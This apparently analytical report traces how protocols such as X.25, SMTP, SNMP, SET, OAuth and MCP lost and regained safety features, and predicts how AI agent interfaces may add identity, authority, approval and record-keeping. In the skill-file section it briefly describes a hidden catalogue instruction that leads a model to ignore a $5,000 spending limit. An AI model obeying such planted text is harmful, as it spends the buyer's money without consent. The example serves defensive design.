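Wiz blames old software, reporting that nearly all the servers it found still used the November 2024 version, from before the protocol included OAuth. But Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found that 89 percent of the 12,520 services it had identified by 28 April 2026 used the March 2025 version and 8 percent used the November 2024 version. A server that supports several versions normally uses the one the client requests, so the two scanners may have requested different versions. If so, the Censys figure is more informative, because a server that uses the March 2025 version must support it. Many of the open servers would then be running software whose standard already specified OAuth, but their owners had not turned it on.

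Servers that use OAuth also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them by hand and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some could let an attacker take over an account. Flaws in automatic registration affected 97 percent of the servers. The team had chosen servers that offered automatic registration, so that figure does not apply to OAuth servers in general, but it supports the decision to retire automatic registration.

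### Command-line tools and skill files

MCP could itself lose ground to something simpler. An agent with access to a computer's command line can run an ordinary program by typing a line of text:

```
pumps order --item P-200 --quantity 40
```

It can also read a skill, a file of written instructions for a particular job. Northfield's skill might name the supplier to use, give the command for placing the order, and require Okafor's consent for any order over $5,000. Neither method requires an MCP server.

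Zhou and colleagues report that Anthropic itself now suggests that skills and command-line tools can often handle tasks on the user's computer, and recommends MCP for reaching remote services, especially from web and mobile applications.

| | Remote MCP server | Command-line tool | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A token, if the server requires one | Whatever login the program has stored | None |
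| Authority | Limits attached to the token | Everything the user's account can do, unless the host restricts it | A written rule that the model may break |
| Approval | The host can ask, and so can the server | The host can ask before it runs the command | A written request to ask |
| Record | Logs at both ends, if kept | The host's log of commands, if kept | None |

Moving from a local MCP server to a command-line tool gives up less than the table might suggest. A local server, like a command-line tool, runs with the user's permissions and takes its credentials from the user's computer. The main loss is structure. With MCP, the host receives a call to `place_order` with a quantity of 40, and can show Okafor exactly that or block the tool by name. A single command line can chain several programs together, which makes it harder for a person to read and harder to check with a simple rule.

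A skill file is weaker because its limits are only text. If Northfield's file sets a $5,000 threshold and a catalogue contains a hidden instruction to ignore it, nothing in the file can stop the model from placing the order. Ordinary code has to enforce the limit, for example in the host or on the supplier's server.

There is no sign so far that these methods are displacing MCP as a whole. Its downloads quadrupled during the first seven months of 2026, but the totals combine local and remote use, so there could be a shift away from local servers that they don't show. MCP is also adding support for skill files, its would-be replacement. The draft of the July specification lists an extension called "Skills over MCP", which lets an agent find and fetch these files through an MCP server.

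When one company buys from another, switching to a command-line tool changes little for the supplier. The `pumps` program still has to send the order over the internet, probably as JSON with a bearer token. But Northfield's host would lose the standard list of tools that marked which calls could spend money.

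## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the eight cases. The years run from the publication of a repair to its wide use, and what counts as wide is a judgement. The table includes SSH and HTTPS as a case in which the safer protocol won and nobody lost anything.

| Case | Feature lost | Kind | Deployed? | What replaced it | Years to wide use | Who forced the repair |
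|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP over X.25 and OSI | Caller addresses and closed user groups | Identity, authority | Yes, under X.25 | Filters on source addresses | Incomplete after 26 | Nobody |
| SMTP over X.400 | Signed messages and receipts | Identity, record | Hardly | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 9 for DMARC, 18 for SPF | Google, Yahoo, then Microsoft |
| SNMP over CMIP and secure SNMPv2 | Party security | Identity, authority | Briefly, by a few | Community strings, then SNMPv3 | Incomplete after 24 | Nobody |
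| SSL over SET | The buyer's signature | Identity, approval, record | Only in trials | 3-D Secure | About 9 in some countries, 19 across Europe | Card companies, then European law |
| SSH and HTTPS over telnet and HTTP | None | – | – | – | Under 1 for SSH, about 23 for HTTPS | Nobody for SSH; browser makers for HTTPS |
| JSON over SOAP, and OAuth 2.0 over 1.0 | Signed requests | Identity, record | Yes | Bearer tokens, then tokens tied to keys | Mostly banking after 3 | Banking standards |
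| A2A over FIPA | Labelled offers and acceptances | Commitment | Mostly in research | Prose that a model interprets | No common repair | Nobody |
| MCP's July 2026 revision | Approval before a server uses the host's model | Approval | By few clients | The server's own access to a model | No repair yet | Nobody |

Users who moved from X.25 to plain IP clearly gave up working protection, as did developers who moved from signed requests to bearer tokens. In the other five cases where a feature disappeared, hardly anyone had been using it.

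The six kinds of safety feature also differed in how often they came back. Every case that had lost its identity check regained one, though often a weaker one. Approval came back widely only in card payments, where European law required it, and commitment has not come back at all.

### Worse is better

The best-known explanation for such outcomes is about programming, not security. Richard Gabriel's essay *The Rise of Worse is Better*, from around 1990, compares two schools of software design. One insists on "the right thing", and the other puts a simple implementation above everything else. BSSw's *When is worse better* summarises the second school as holding that a design should cover as many cases as it can without losing simplicity, and that it is slightly better to be simple than correct.

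Gabriel illustrated this with an argument between a programmer from MIT and one who worked on Unix, about what should happen when an interruption arrives while the operating system is doing a long job for a program. The MIT programmer thought the system should back out and later resume the job by itself. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and the program had to notice it and ask again. The Unix programmer said the MIT approach was too complex, and that anyone could add a check and a loop. JSON over HTTP leaves Northfield in the same position as the Unix program when its connection drops halfway through an order for 40 pumps. The protocol stays simple because every buyer has to write the retry code.

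Gabriel predicted that a simple system that runs on cheap machines and does 50 to 80 percent of what people want would first spread. Its users would then learn to expect less. Finally, because so many people depended on it, they would improve it until it was almost the right thing.

The spread of TCP/IP, SMTP and SNMP fits the first stage well, but the last stage is less convincing for safety features. Engineers improved SNMP, and administrators adopted SNMPv2c for its larger counters, but many never moved to SNMPv3, which added security. Users press for improvements when they notice a fault, and a missing signature causes no trouble until somebody forges a message or disputes an order.

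SSH was safer and more elaborate than telnet, but it still fits the pattern, because among the secure designs it was the half-right one that was easy to install. Thaler and Aboba compare it with telnet using Kerberos, which needed a separate login server, and with IPsec, which encrypts IP traffic and needed keys or certificates in advance. SSH accepted an unknown server's key on the first visit. Users liked this, despite criticism from experts.

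### Security matters after the protocol succeeds

Thaler and Aboba reached a similar view by comparing protocols. They found that early success depends mostly on meeting a real need and letting people adopt the protocol gradually, a few at a time. If competing protocols are equal on both, the one with freely available specifications and code wins. Good design and security matter little at this stage. Attackers have little reason to study a protocol that few people use, so its weaknesses don't hurt it until later.

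RADIUS and TACACS+, which are outside the eight cases, both check the logins of people who connect to a network. TACACS+ supported encryption and had the better design in most respects, but RADIUS was more widely adopted because its specification and code came out earlier. WEP, the first encryption for wifi, spread despite serious faults because each network owner could turn it on independently and had no alternative.

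None of the eight cases contradicts the finding about early success. The simple protocols all won with known weaknesses, some of which their designers had written down.

Thaler and Aboba add that a popular protocol can survive security flaws if people can extend it. They call the combination of flaws and poor extensibility "deadly", and cite early online games that failed because players could cheat. Email survived partly because domain owners could publish new DNS records and add new header lines without replacing SMTP. SNMPv3's designers later made the security scheme itself replaceable.

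Extensibility has drawbacks, though. An extension is optional at first, so attackers can keep using the old form. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, warns that running two protocols together generally doubles the number of places to attack and lets an attacker choose the weaker protocol. It is also much easier to leave room for a feature than to get people to use it. Thaler cites SNMP's original security field as an example of a mechanism that designers reserved for the future without knowing how anyone would use it.

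### The race for developers

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an economic reason for adding security late. Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, it becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching away from it is costly. Markets like this tend to have one winner, so a company has good reason to follow the approach Anderson summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", releasing the product early and repairing it afterwards.

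The company also has to attract developers to write programs for its product. Compulsory security makes their work harder, so in Anderson's words it "would subtract value". The company therefore prefers to leave the burden of security to users, who arrive later and have less choice.

Anderson's argument closely fits MCP and OAuth 2.0. MCP's first version asked little of developers, and its login rules were added four months later. OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement that developers calculate signatures. The argument fits the older cases less well, because the US government paid for TCP/IP, and the engineers who created SNMP had no product to defend. Profit therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the designers of both protocols still wanted early adopters.

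SNMP got its security right in version 3, but by then its users had equipment that worked with version 1. The switching costs that had discouraged them from moving to rival protocols also discouraged them from moving to the new version.

### The hourglass

TCP/IP's success also has a more mathematical explanation. Engineers often draw the internet as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of network at the bottom, and IP as the narrow waist. In *On the Hourglass Model*, Beck (2016) asked what follows if the protocol at the waist provides fewer guarantees.

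He calls one specification weaker than another if the stronger one implies everything the weaker one guarantees. For any such pair, the result is:

```
systems that can provide WEAK        include  all that can provide STRONG
applications that can run on STRONG  include  all that can run on WEAK
```

By definition, any system that provides the stronger guarantee also provides the weaker one, and a program that needs only the weaker guarantee also works with the stronger one. A protocol with weaker guarantees at the waist of the hourglass therefore runs on more systems but supports fewer applications, which many people who draw the hourglass get wrong.

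Suppose a weak specification requires a network only to try to deliver each packet, while a strong one also requires it to guarantee that the packet's source address is true. Satellite links, packet radio and X.25 could all meet the weak specification, but the strong one would have excluded any network that couldn't guarantee its senders' addresses.

An application counts as possible if programmers can build it on top of the waist with acceptable effort. Only some of the lost features meet this test. Signed orders are possible on plain IP because Northfield's computer can sign an order before sending it. A defence against floods of forged packets is not, because the flood fills the victim's connection before any program on the victim's computer can act. Engineers could restore signatures in email and web requests without changing IP, but the operators of the underlying networks would have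 to filter source addresses.

Beck concludes that designers should decide which applications they must support, then choose the weakest specification that supports them all. He considers the choice of applications the most important decision. Clark's ranking of the internet's goals, which put accountability last, worked much like a list of necessary applications. If Clark and his colleagues had counted protection from forged addresses as necessary, plain IP would have been too weak by Beck's test.

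The theorem covers what people could build, not what they will build or buy. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) cautions that the theorem captures one consideration among many, and adds that strengthening the waist sometimes excludes no systems. MCP's rule that a server must reject a request whose headers and body name different tools may be an example, since any server can compare two names. The hourglass model also explains little about SET, because home computers could run SET's wallet but their owners had no reason to install it.

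### When adoption pays

To explain why some repairs spread, a model has to include what each party gains and pays. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, supply one in which a user's benefit grows as others adopt, while the cost stays fixed. In a simple version of their model, a party adopts when

```
b0 + b1·n + p  >  c
```

- `b0` is what the party gains by adopting alone.
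- `b1` is the further gain if everyone else adopts too.
- `n` is the share who have already adopted, from 0 to 1.
- `p` is the penalty that a gatekeeper imposes on those who don't adopt.
- `c` is the cost of adopting.

If `b0` = 1, `b1` = 10 and `c` = 4, then with no gatekeeper, nobody adopts unless 1 + 10n > 4, where n is the share who already have. That requires n to be above 30 percent. If a gatekeeper imposes a penalty of 3 on non-adopters, the condition becomes 4 + 10n > 4, which holds as soon as anyone has adopted.

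| Share already using the feature | Gain without a gatekeeper | Gain with p = 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

If everyone adopted, each party would gain 11 at a cost of 4. But the first adopter gains only 1 for the same cost, so without a gatekeeper nobody starts. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. A gatekeeper may not need to penalise everyone, or to do so permanently, because once 31 percent have adopted, the remaining parties gain enough to join without the penalty.

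These numbers are only illustrative. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add more value than later ones, which lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. Real parties also have different costs, so adoption usually spreads gradually rather than all at once at a single tipping point. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) accounts for some of this by simulating internet providers that each adopt secure routing only when the benefits to them outweigh the costs.

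### SSH, S/MIME and DMARC in the model

An administrator who installed SSH protected her own passwords at once, so it was worth installing even if nobody else adopted it. Ozment and Schechter point out that people mostly use SSH within one organisation, so an organisation gets nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines.

S/MIME, which signs email for each person, is at the other extreme. According to the blog post *Understand the importance of a key in crypto design*, Microsoft's Outlook Express could sign all outgoing mail if the user ticked a box, but the user also needed a certificate, and even the free ones were cumbersome to get. The post puts more of the blame on the designers' assumption that each user had one main private key, which meant that every use of that key needed strong protection. *H3* (2007), on the security blog Financial Cryptography, blames the tick box itself,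 arguing that too few people use secure modes that they must turn on for the makers to learn anything from them.

The simple condition leaves out the cost of rejecting unsigned mail, which cuts the receiver off from everyone who hasn't adopted. If losing contact with all of them would cost 5, the condition becomes

```
1 + 10n  >  4 + 5(1 − n)
```

and the threshold rises from 30 percent to about 53 percent. Ozment and Schechter saw a way around this. If a domain could announce securely that it always authenticates its messages, receivers could reject unauthenticated messages from that domain and keep accepting mail from others. They proposed to do this with DNSSEC.

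DMARC applied much the same idea nine years later, using ordinary DNS records. Through its record, Northfield asks receivers to reject only mail forged in its name, so the supplier does not have to cut off its other customers. DMARC also took less work to adopt than S/MIME because one administrator could act for every employee. Its `b0` was still small, and most domain owners ignored it until Google and Yahoo introduced a penalty for not using it.

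| Feature | Gain from adopting alone | Further gain as others adopt | Cost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | High | Low | Low | None needed |
| S/MIME | Near zero | High | High, for each person | None |
| DMARC | Low | Moderate | Low, for each organisation | High for bulk senders since 2024 |
| SNMPv3 | Moderate | Low | High, for each device | Almost none |
| Source-address filters | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate | Almost none |

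These ratings are judgements, but the bottom row follows from the model. An internet provider gains from other providers' filters whether or not it installs its own, so `b1` is close to zero and a larger `n` doesn't help. Only a penalty, a subsidy or goodwill can change the provider's decision. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's similar observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but hardly $1 to stop those computers attacking somebody else.

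### False alarms

In *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (2019), Google engineer Brian Trammell proposes a different reason why optional security fails. He compares how often a security feature stops an attack with how often it breaks something legitimate. Suppose that in every 100,000 messages, a check stops one forged order but also blocks 100 genuine ones. The supplier will probably turn the check off.

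A site that adopts DNSSEC becomes unreachable for visitors whose DNS software handles it incorrectly, as Lian, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013). Security measures also disrupted legitimate use when Yahoo's DMARC policy broke mailing lists in 2014 and when shoppers gave up at 3-D Secure's password page.

Trammell's explanation fits inside the adoption model, because false alarms are part of the cost `c`. It improves on treating that cost as fixed, because `c` can fall over time as better tools reduce the alarms, and `b0` rises when an attack becomes more common.

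### What a gatekeeper can and cannot force

A gatekeeper can get people to adopt a protocol only if the penalty for not adopting it outweighs the burden of doing so. But turning people away also hurts the gatekeeper, which is why Visa and Mastercard never refused SSL payments to promote SET. Ozment and Schechter note that the same companies did require online merchants to use HTTPS. Every browser already supported it, so the rule turned away few customers.

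That requirement did not spread HTTPS to the rest of the web. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. A news site gained nothing when shops adopted HTTPS, so no tipping point followed. Where `b1` is small, the gatekeeper has to reach everyone, as browser makers eventually did.

Browser makers also had to act together because, as Trammell observes, users blame the browser if it alone warns about sites that used to work. They could coordinate the warnings because there were only a few large makers. Thaler makes the more general point that competitors who fear losing customers may need an outside organisation to get them to change at the same time, as the Internet Society did for the launch of IPv6 in 2012.

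Liability rules can encourage companies to improve security, as a gatekeeper can, but without refusing anybody. Anderson compared cash machine fraud across countries. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. The card companies later used liability rules in the same way for 3-D Secure and chip cards.

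Enforcement by gatekeepers, however, favours large companies. Arkko and Hardie report that defences against spam work better for big email providers and have contributed to further concentration. Repairing email therefore gave users better evidence of who sent a message but left them with fewer providers to choose from.

### Coarse repairs and one-sided repairs

Fixes that check only part of what a complete fix would check have generally been more successful. DMARC, which identifies the organisation sending an email, spread much further than S/MIME, which identifies the person. 3-D Secure checks the buyer without signing the order, and succeeded where SET did not. Ordinary HTTPS certificates, which prove control of a domain, remain in use, but browsers have dropped their special display for certificates that also verify a company.

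Internet routing shows the same pattern outside the eight cases. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. RPKI lets a network check whether the network that originated an announcement has a right to those addresses. BGPsec goes further by having every network along the path sign the route. Trammell reports that this fuller protection gives early adopters little benefit until almost every network has it. RPKI was spreading by 2019, helped by one small Dutch operator that began rejecting invalid routes and told others that nothing bad had happened.

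DNSSEC, a more complete repair that has to work at every level of the DNS, spread slowly. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds internet software, reported that about 6 percent of the million most popular domains used it in June 2022. Some national registries achieved much higher adoption by paying for correctly signed domains, so a subsidy can partly offset the slow adoption of a more complete repair.

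Coarser repairs take less effort because fewer people have to act, but coarseness isn't enough by itself. Source-address filters are as coarse as a repair can be, since they identify only a network, yet a quarter of tested networks still let out packets with forged addresses.

Features that one side can adopt alone also return sooner. A supplier can accept idempotency keys to prevent duplicate orders without waiting for a standard, and Let's Encrypt let website owners add HTTPS without asking visitors to change anything. Tokens tied to keys have spread more slowly because three programs have to change. A larger survey gives this pattern some support. In *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015) searched the IETF's documents for characteristics that predict a protocol's success. Retrofits are nearly always extensions, and in the survey's preliminary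 results, compatibility with older software was crucial for extensions and new versions but not for new protocols.

These two patterns help explain why commitment and approval lag behind identity. A server can verify identity by checking a domain, without knowing anything about pumps. But both companies have to agree on what an offer is before they can recognise one, and someone has to involve Okafor to show that Okafor approved it.

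### Eight cases chosen with hindsight

Eight cases is a small sample, drawn from famous contests whose winners were already known. Such a sample tends to miss rich protocols that won without a contest, because they rarely become famous. Chip cards, for instance, displaced the much simpler magnetic stripe, and would count against any claim that the lean design usually wins. Thaler and Aboba's sample has the same problem, though it does contain failures. They write that they included only a sampling of cases "sufficient to justify the conclusions".

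The eight cases are not independent. A2A and MCP both run over HTTP and rely on HTTPS for protection, so the web's success helped decide several of the outcomes in the table. The same few companies and the IETF also appear in most of the cases.

Random samples would be better evidence. An IETF study checked whether people had used the technology in 20 randomly chosen IETF documents from each of 1998, 2008 and 2018, but by its own account such samples are too small for general statistics. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) covers 8,711 documents and presents statistical models of which protocols people deploy. Both studies are about whole protocols, so a comparable count of lost and restored safety features would have to start from scratch.

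The effect of simplicity is also hard to separate from the effects of free code and good timing. TCP/IP and SMTP came free with Unix, SNMP products appeared within months, and SSL was already in the browser. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) stresses that the IETF expected working programs alongside its proposals, while OSI's committees negotiated on paper. Thaler and Aboba report that many people credit free code for IP's victory over Novell's rival protocol IPX, which was arguably better designed and had no more safety features than IP. If that is right, OSI might have won had it been free and early.

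Free code was not enough where adopters gained little by adopting a protocol alone. FIPA's agent language had a free toolkit, and S/MIME was already on millions of computers, yet neither came into general use.

The richer protocols' features were often faulty as well. X.400's signed token let a thief claim somebody else's message in some circumstances, party security was unworkable on large networks, and XML signatures let attackers into Amazon's cloud. Comparing the winner with the loser's specification assumes that the loser's features would work, but there is evidence that several of them would not have worked.

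The adoption model has its own weakness because nobody measured `b0`, `b1` or `c` before these contests. After a failure, anyone can say that the cost must have been too high. Thaler warns that even people who plan a change tend to misjudge others' incentives through "wishful thinking". A fair test would need estimates written down before anyone knows the outcome.

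## What the cases predict for AI agent interfaces

In the earlier cases, identity features usually returned first, while approval and commitment features lagged. AI agent interfaces may follow the same order. Each prediction below has a deadline, an observation that would refute it, and a rough probability based on judgement.

Alan Chan and colleagues (2025) make the safety case for such features in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems and protocols outside the agents. These would tie an agent's actions to someone responsible, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and remedy harm. Even a well-behaved agent can't show a supplier whom it acts for without outside help, and it is hard to stop a badly behaved agent if nobody knows who runs it.

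### Identity: which company runs the agent

Websites usually recognise an agent by its IP address or by its User-Agent string, a line of text in each request that any program can copy. A protocol called Web Bot Auth adds a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify it for the IETF. Suppose Northfield's purchasing agent runs on the servers of a company at agenthost.example. Its order for 40 pumps would begin like this:

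```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: pumps.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agenthost.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796637600;expires=1796637660;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:K2qGT5...:
```

The supplier's server checks the signature using the public keys that agenthost.example publishes at a fixed address. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity too.

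The signature above covers only the supplier's domain and the address of the keys. It is valid for one minute, and anyone who captures it in that time could attach it to an order for 400 pumps. The agent can also sign a hash of the order, but the draft does not require this because most automated traffic only reads pages.

The agent's operator has to manage keys and sign requests, and in return it may get into more sites. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to IETF engineers, called agents "guilty by association" because sites associate automation with abuse. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how much this costs them. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites and changed only the name that their program gave. Sites that served the program as Chrome refused it this often under other names:

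| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| AI agents and crawlers | 18–28% |

Anthropic's real page fetcher, using an address that Anthropic publishes, received 77 percent of 180 pages that had refused an imitation with the same name. The address proved the fetcher's identity without a signature, but the result suggests that sites often object to the unverified claim of identity more than to the agent. Cloudflare and Akamai, which stand between sites and their visitors, served 49 percent of the sites and accounted for 75 percent of the refusals, so they are well placed to act as gatekeepers.

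However, 61 percent of the refusals disappeared when the same program called itself Chrome. Gmail can reject unauthenticated mail, but a website can't reject every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. It can refuse unsigned requests that use the name of an agent known to sign its requests, much as DMARC rejects mail forged in Northfield's name, but an agent that pretends to be a person's browser would still get through.

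Adoption of Web Bot Auth has begun. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and built it into its verified bots programme that July, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some and calls its implementation experimental. Meta's Muse began signing around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta in late October.

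By the end of 2028, most requests from the three most-used agents that run on their operators' servers will probably carry a signature that identifies the operator (80 percent). A published count from a large network showing that most of these requests were still unsigned would refute this prediction.

Small operators may fare worse. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that an operator has to apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and send enough traffic to have its bot recognised, and that Cloudflare removes bots whose traffic goes quiet. Gmail's rules made people who run their own mail servers similarly dependent on Gmail.

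If a signature identifies only the operator, a site also can't tell that operator's customers apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, just as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. Cloudflare has taken a step in this direction with a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site block one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

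### Authority: what the user has allowed

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues, is the leading academic proposal. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login protocol built on OAuth, with three linked credentials. For Northfield, one would identify Okafor, another would describe the agent, and a delegation token would connect the two and state limits, such as "pumps and parts, up to $15,000, until 31 December". The supplier would check that all three match before accepting the order.

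The supplier in the pump dispute has the most to gain. Cloudflare argues that websites bear the cost of nearly all of 14 problems caused by agents, including disputed purchases (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare has an interest in this view because it sells protection to websites, but the supplier would probably agree.

Northfield's login system and the agent's operator have to produce the delegation token, though, and Northfield and the operator gain little until suppliers accept it. The supplier can already limit an agent without their help by issuing an OAuth token with a narrow scope.

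In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but did not name its members. Governments are not much further along. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that US agencies had no unified system for establishing agents' identities. Any delegation scheme would need such a system first.

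By the end of 2029, fewer than one in ten of the 1,000 most visited online shops will probably accept limits stated in a credential from the buyer's side, not counting payment mandates (80 percent confidence). A survey that found one in ten or more would refute this.

### Commitment: what each side has promised

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) proposes that each party keep a permanent ledger and that a commitment depend on what both ledgers record, not on whether a message arrived. Routine updates would not have to wait for the other side, but decisions that change the state of a deal would need both signatures. If the supplier withdrew its offer just as Northfield accepted it, the missing countersignature would show that they had not yet agreed.

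Liu uses a working version every day to coordinate his own agents, but the part that would connect different people is still a design. He describes the need for both sides to join a platform as "the graveyard of security protocols", and proposes sending messages over channels people already use. That removes one obstacle, but Northfield and its supplier would still need the same definition of an offer, and neither would benefit until both had adopted it.

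Some narrower schemes look easier to adopt. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for consent and compensation when agents use websites, and AP2 already has merchants sign the checkout. EDI has had standard purchase orders and acknowledgements for decades, and large retailers have required their suppliers to use it. A dominant buyer could likewise require a standard protocol for agents in its own trade.

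A general format is much less likely. By the end of 2030, companies in three unrelated trades will probably (85 percent) not be using the same format of signed offer and acceptance for agents' regular orders. Published evidence of such use, beyond trials, would refute this prediction.

### Approval: whether a person agreed

As with MCP, the other company usually has to trust the host's claim that a person agreed. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that several organisations are building human approval layers for agents. They include the FIDO Alliance and GLEIF, which oversees a system of identification codes for companies. Signed payment mandates are the most developed version of these layers.

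Approval takes time from the person who delegated the work to save time. If Okafor has to confirm 60 small orders a day, she will probably stop reading them, and her signature will then prove very little. Companies that make agents worry about losing customers to products that interrupt them less, much as American shops worried about 3-D Secure. Approval mainly benefits whoever would otherwise pay for a disputed order.

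Agents may not yet be doing much that needs approval. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests in one month went to product and search pages, not to checkout.

Card companies can require evidence of approval by changing who pays for fraud, but nobody has that power over agents' other actions, such as deleting a database or cancelling a contract. So through the end of 2029, the core rules of MCP and A2A will probably not require proof, verifiable by the other party, that a person approved an action (85 percent). This prediction would be wrong if a version of either protocol released by then required such proof for any class of action.

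### Records: what happened

Companies need logs of what their agents do to find faults, but sharing those logs is harder. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that the privacy A2A gives agents also makes it harder to work out who is liable. They expect practical systems to need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. A company that supplied such a trail would pay to store it and might give the other side proof of the company's own mistakes.

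Extra information can also do harm. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, designed a richer rival to A2A that labels each answer with the model that produced it and that model's confidence. In a small test where one model combined answers from three others, unreliable confidence labels made the combined answers worse than having no labels. Agents' reports about themselves therefore need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

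The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically, and requires the companies that supply or use them to keep those logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring, and those used as safety components in water supply. If Northfield operated in Europe, the rule might cover an agent that controlled its pumps for safety, but probably not one that only bought pumps.

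These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. Even once they apply, the Act would not require Northfield's logs to match its supplier's or carry the supplier's signature.

Private logs will therefore spread much sooner than shared evidence. It is likely (80 percent) that by the end of 2029 none of the five most-used MCP hosts will by default store a server-signed receipt for each completed action.

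### Revocation: stopping, withdrawing and undoing

Stopping an agent is the easiest of these, because its operator can do it alone and the user benefits immediately. Withdrawing its permissions takes longer to take effect everywhere. Web Bot Auth, for example, has no revocation message. An operator whose key is stolen can remove the key from its published list, but other servers may keep using saved copies of the list. In Meunier and Major's example, a server may keep a copy for a day.

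Undoing an action depends on the other party. Chan and colleagues include rollbacks in their agent infrastructure, and a bank might reverse a payment. But once a stranger has read a confidential file, nobody can undo the disclosure, as the Drift thefts showed.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The practices deal more with what an operator should do with its own agents than with how one company could stop another's.

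By the end of 2028, each of the three most-used consumer agents will probably let its user stop a task and disconnect all linked accounts from one screen (90 percent). Through the end of 2029, the core specifications of both MCP and A2A will probably lack a standard request to reverse a completed action (80 percent).

### Who could require the slower features

The IETF is working mainly on identity. Its Web Bot Auth group was due to submit finished specifications by April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but adopted its first protocol draft only in September. The draft leaves authorization and delegation to other work. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts a community group on agent protocols, but such groups' reports are not W3C standards.

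NIST has started a series of articles on agent identity, authentication and authorization with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September it also finished guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). Private companies do not have to follow this advice. US agencies could require the same protections from their suppliers, but the federal order to buy OSI equipment shows that a purchasing rule achieves little when good products don't exist.

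*AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members in October 2026. The foundation can change MCP's specification and test whether software follows it, but it can't act as a gatekeeper the way Gmail does because it has no customers to turn away. Its members could, for instance by refusing to connect their AI applications to servers that don't sign receipts, but they would also bear much of the burden.

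Liability law already covers agents to some extent. Liu notes that since the 1990s US statutes have treated an automated agent as a tool of the person who uses it, and that a 2024 United Nations model law takes a similar approach. Northfield would therefore struggle to avoid the bill by blaming its software, which gives it a good reason to control its agent.

The same rule gives the supplier less reason to demand proof of Okafor's approval, because the supplier may be able to enforce the order without that proof. A rule that made suppliers bear the loss on large disputed orders unless they held such proof would give them a reason to demand it, much as the 2015 liability rule gave American shops a reason to accept chip cards.

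### Whether the earlier cases are a good guide

AI agents differ from the earlier cases in at least three ways that could bring safety features back faster. One is that AI can now write much of the code for a standard as complicated as SET. Prakash's richer protocol runs as an add-on to existing agent software and requires no changes to it.

In the adoption model, cheaper code lowers the cost `c` but does not raise what the first adopter gains. Prakash's protocol did not significantly improve answer quality over an A2A-style baseline, so most developers would have little reason to install it. Party security in SNMP failed mainly because administrators had to configure it. AI could now do some of that work, but it can't make two companies agree on what counts as an offer.

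Control is also more concentrated than it was for email or SNMP. According to Southern, agents from two companies made most of the agent requests that one security firm observed in a month. A few such companies could adopt signed orders together, as a few browser makers did with warnings about HTTP.

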